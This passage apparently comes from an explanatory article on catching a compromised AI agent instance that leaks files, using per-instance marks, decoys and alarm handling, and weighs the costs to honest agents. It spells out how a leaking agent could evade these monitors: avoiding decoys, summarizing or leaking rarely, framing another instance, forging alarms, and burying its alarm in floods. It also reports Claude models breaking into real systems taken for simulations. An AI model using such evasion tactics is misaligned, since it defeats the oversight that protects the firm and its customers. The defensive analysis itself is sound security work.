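| Share of decoys a compromised 417 avoids | Chance of a quiet month | Probability that 417 is compromised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
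| None | About 1 in a billion | Practically zero |
| 90% | 21% | 18% |
| 99% | 86% | 47% |
| All | 100% | 51% |

The last figure is slightly above 50% because an honest instance occasionally blunders into a decoy and a perfectly careful leaker never does.

The firm would need about three quiet months to bring the probability down to 1% at 90% avoidance, and more than three years at 99%. It doesn't know which avoidance rate applies. Its security staff can act as the leaker and measure how many decoys they avoid, but a real leaker may be more or less careful than they are.

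If all 1,000 instances are quiet, it is less likely that any of them is compromised, but the silence doesn't help identify which one might be.

### Leaking less

A leaker that expects marks can summarize a file instead of copying its wording. Marks made by varying the facts can survive this, but the firm then needs more leaks to identify the source. If each summary reveals one fact with four possible versions, the firm needs five summaries to narrow 1,000 suspects to the source and about one innocent instance. Summarizing also makes the leak less valuable to anyone who needs exact prices or proof that the document is genuine.

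An agent that leaks only rarely also slows the search. If 417 leaks one in 50 of the files it reads, finding it by halving the group of suspects ten times would take about 500 files. If each agent's copy of every file carries its own mark from the start, one leaked passage could be enough. But because the firm can't know which file will leak, it has to mark every confidential file and protect the registry for years.

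A leaker that did both would need to read about 250 files to leak five summaries. The firm may never catch such a leaker with marks, but it also loses much less than it would to one that copies everything.

### Framing another instance

An instance that knows about marks can use them to frame another instance. If 88 gets 417's version of the pricing file and leaks it, the registry points to 417.

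If 88 took the marks from a stolen registry, the firm can expose this by borrowing from the honeyword system again. It stores ten marks for each instance but issues only one, and a separate server records which one the firm issued. Somebody who reads the registry to frame 417 has a one in ten chance of picking the right mark, and using any of the other nine would show that the registry has leaked. This requires ten times as many marks, so for 1,000 instances a file would need at least 14 two-way wording choices instead of ten.

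This fails if 88 copied the text from 417's own file. The firm's best protection then is to name 417 only if it has separate evidence, such as a record that 417 sent something out at the right time. Some real leakers will go unnamed as a result. If 30% of leaks don't appear in the logs, the firm will lack that evidence in 30% of the cases where 417 is the source.

An attacker could also frame an instance with a false alarm. Ghifiardi's system acts on a decoy's alarm only if it comes from the decoy's network address, has a valid signature and is less than 30 seconds old. It rejected forged and replayed alarms, and a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests while the attacker was locked out. But the system identifies clients by network address, so if 40 sandboxes share one address, a single alarm would lock out all 40.

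Decoys can also mislead the firm. Cordeiro and colleagues showed that an attacker who recognised one kind of decoy could stop it working while a basic check still reported it as running. With another kind, the attacker could change the information that later visitors received. They reported the flaws to the programs' maintainers. A firm can access each decoy every day to confirm that the alarm still works, and store the decoys' records elsewhere, but it must also keep the decoy programs up to date.

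### Too many alarms

A leaker can also hide the alarm it triggers among hundreds of others. For example, it could leave a note that leads honest agents to a decoy and so triggers more alarms. If investigators can examine 20 alarms a day and 200 arrive, the leaker's alarm has about a 10% chance of being examined that day.

People can't solve this by concentrating harder. Anthropic reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew. Anthropic had more success with a sandbox that let the agent do more without asking, which cut requests by 84%.

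The equivalent for decoys is to treat 200 alarms from one decoy as a single event, look for what led the agents there, and replace the decoy. The leaker's alarm may be one of the 200, so the firm should save the records of every instance in the group before closing the event. It should also look first at alarms from decoys that no document mentions, because a planted note can't easily lead other agents to those decoys unless the leaker has found them.

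### What honest agents and their users pay

The best way to respond to an agent that avoids decoys is to put them where it has to look, but honest agents look there too. In one of Ghifiardi's later runs, an honest agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debugging page anyway, used the fake key it found there, and lost its access. In another run, with a different model, the honest agent saw the fake key and did not use it. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are limited and easy to reverse, such as blocking the agent for 15 minutes.

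False information also accumulates. If one file in 50 contains a false figure and a report draws on 30 files, there is about a 45% chance that at least one of the 30 contains a false figure. Tracebit's fake security report carries a similar risk outside a test environment, because an honest engineer who believes it may leave real weaknesses unfixed.

Knowing that traps exist can slow honest work as well. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study of 130 professional security testers in which those told there might be decoys made less progress, even when they couldn't identify the decoys. That helps a firm against an attacker, but an honest agent given the same warning may refuse to use a real database because it looks suspicious.

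Constant testing could have a worse effect, because an agent that often meets fake customers and staged emergencies has some reason to doubt the real ones. Claude models have already broken into real systems that they took for simulations. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as cheema quotes it, advises the model to act "as if the consequences may be real". A firm can support this by staging tasks rarely and never telling agents that a system is fake when it might be real.

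It also helps to give agents and staff somewhere to ask whether a resource is real. Whoever answers has to find out first why the asker needs the resource, because a leaker could otherwise check every key it finds.
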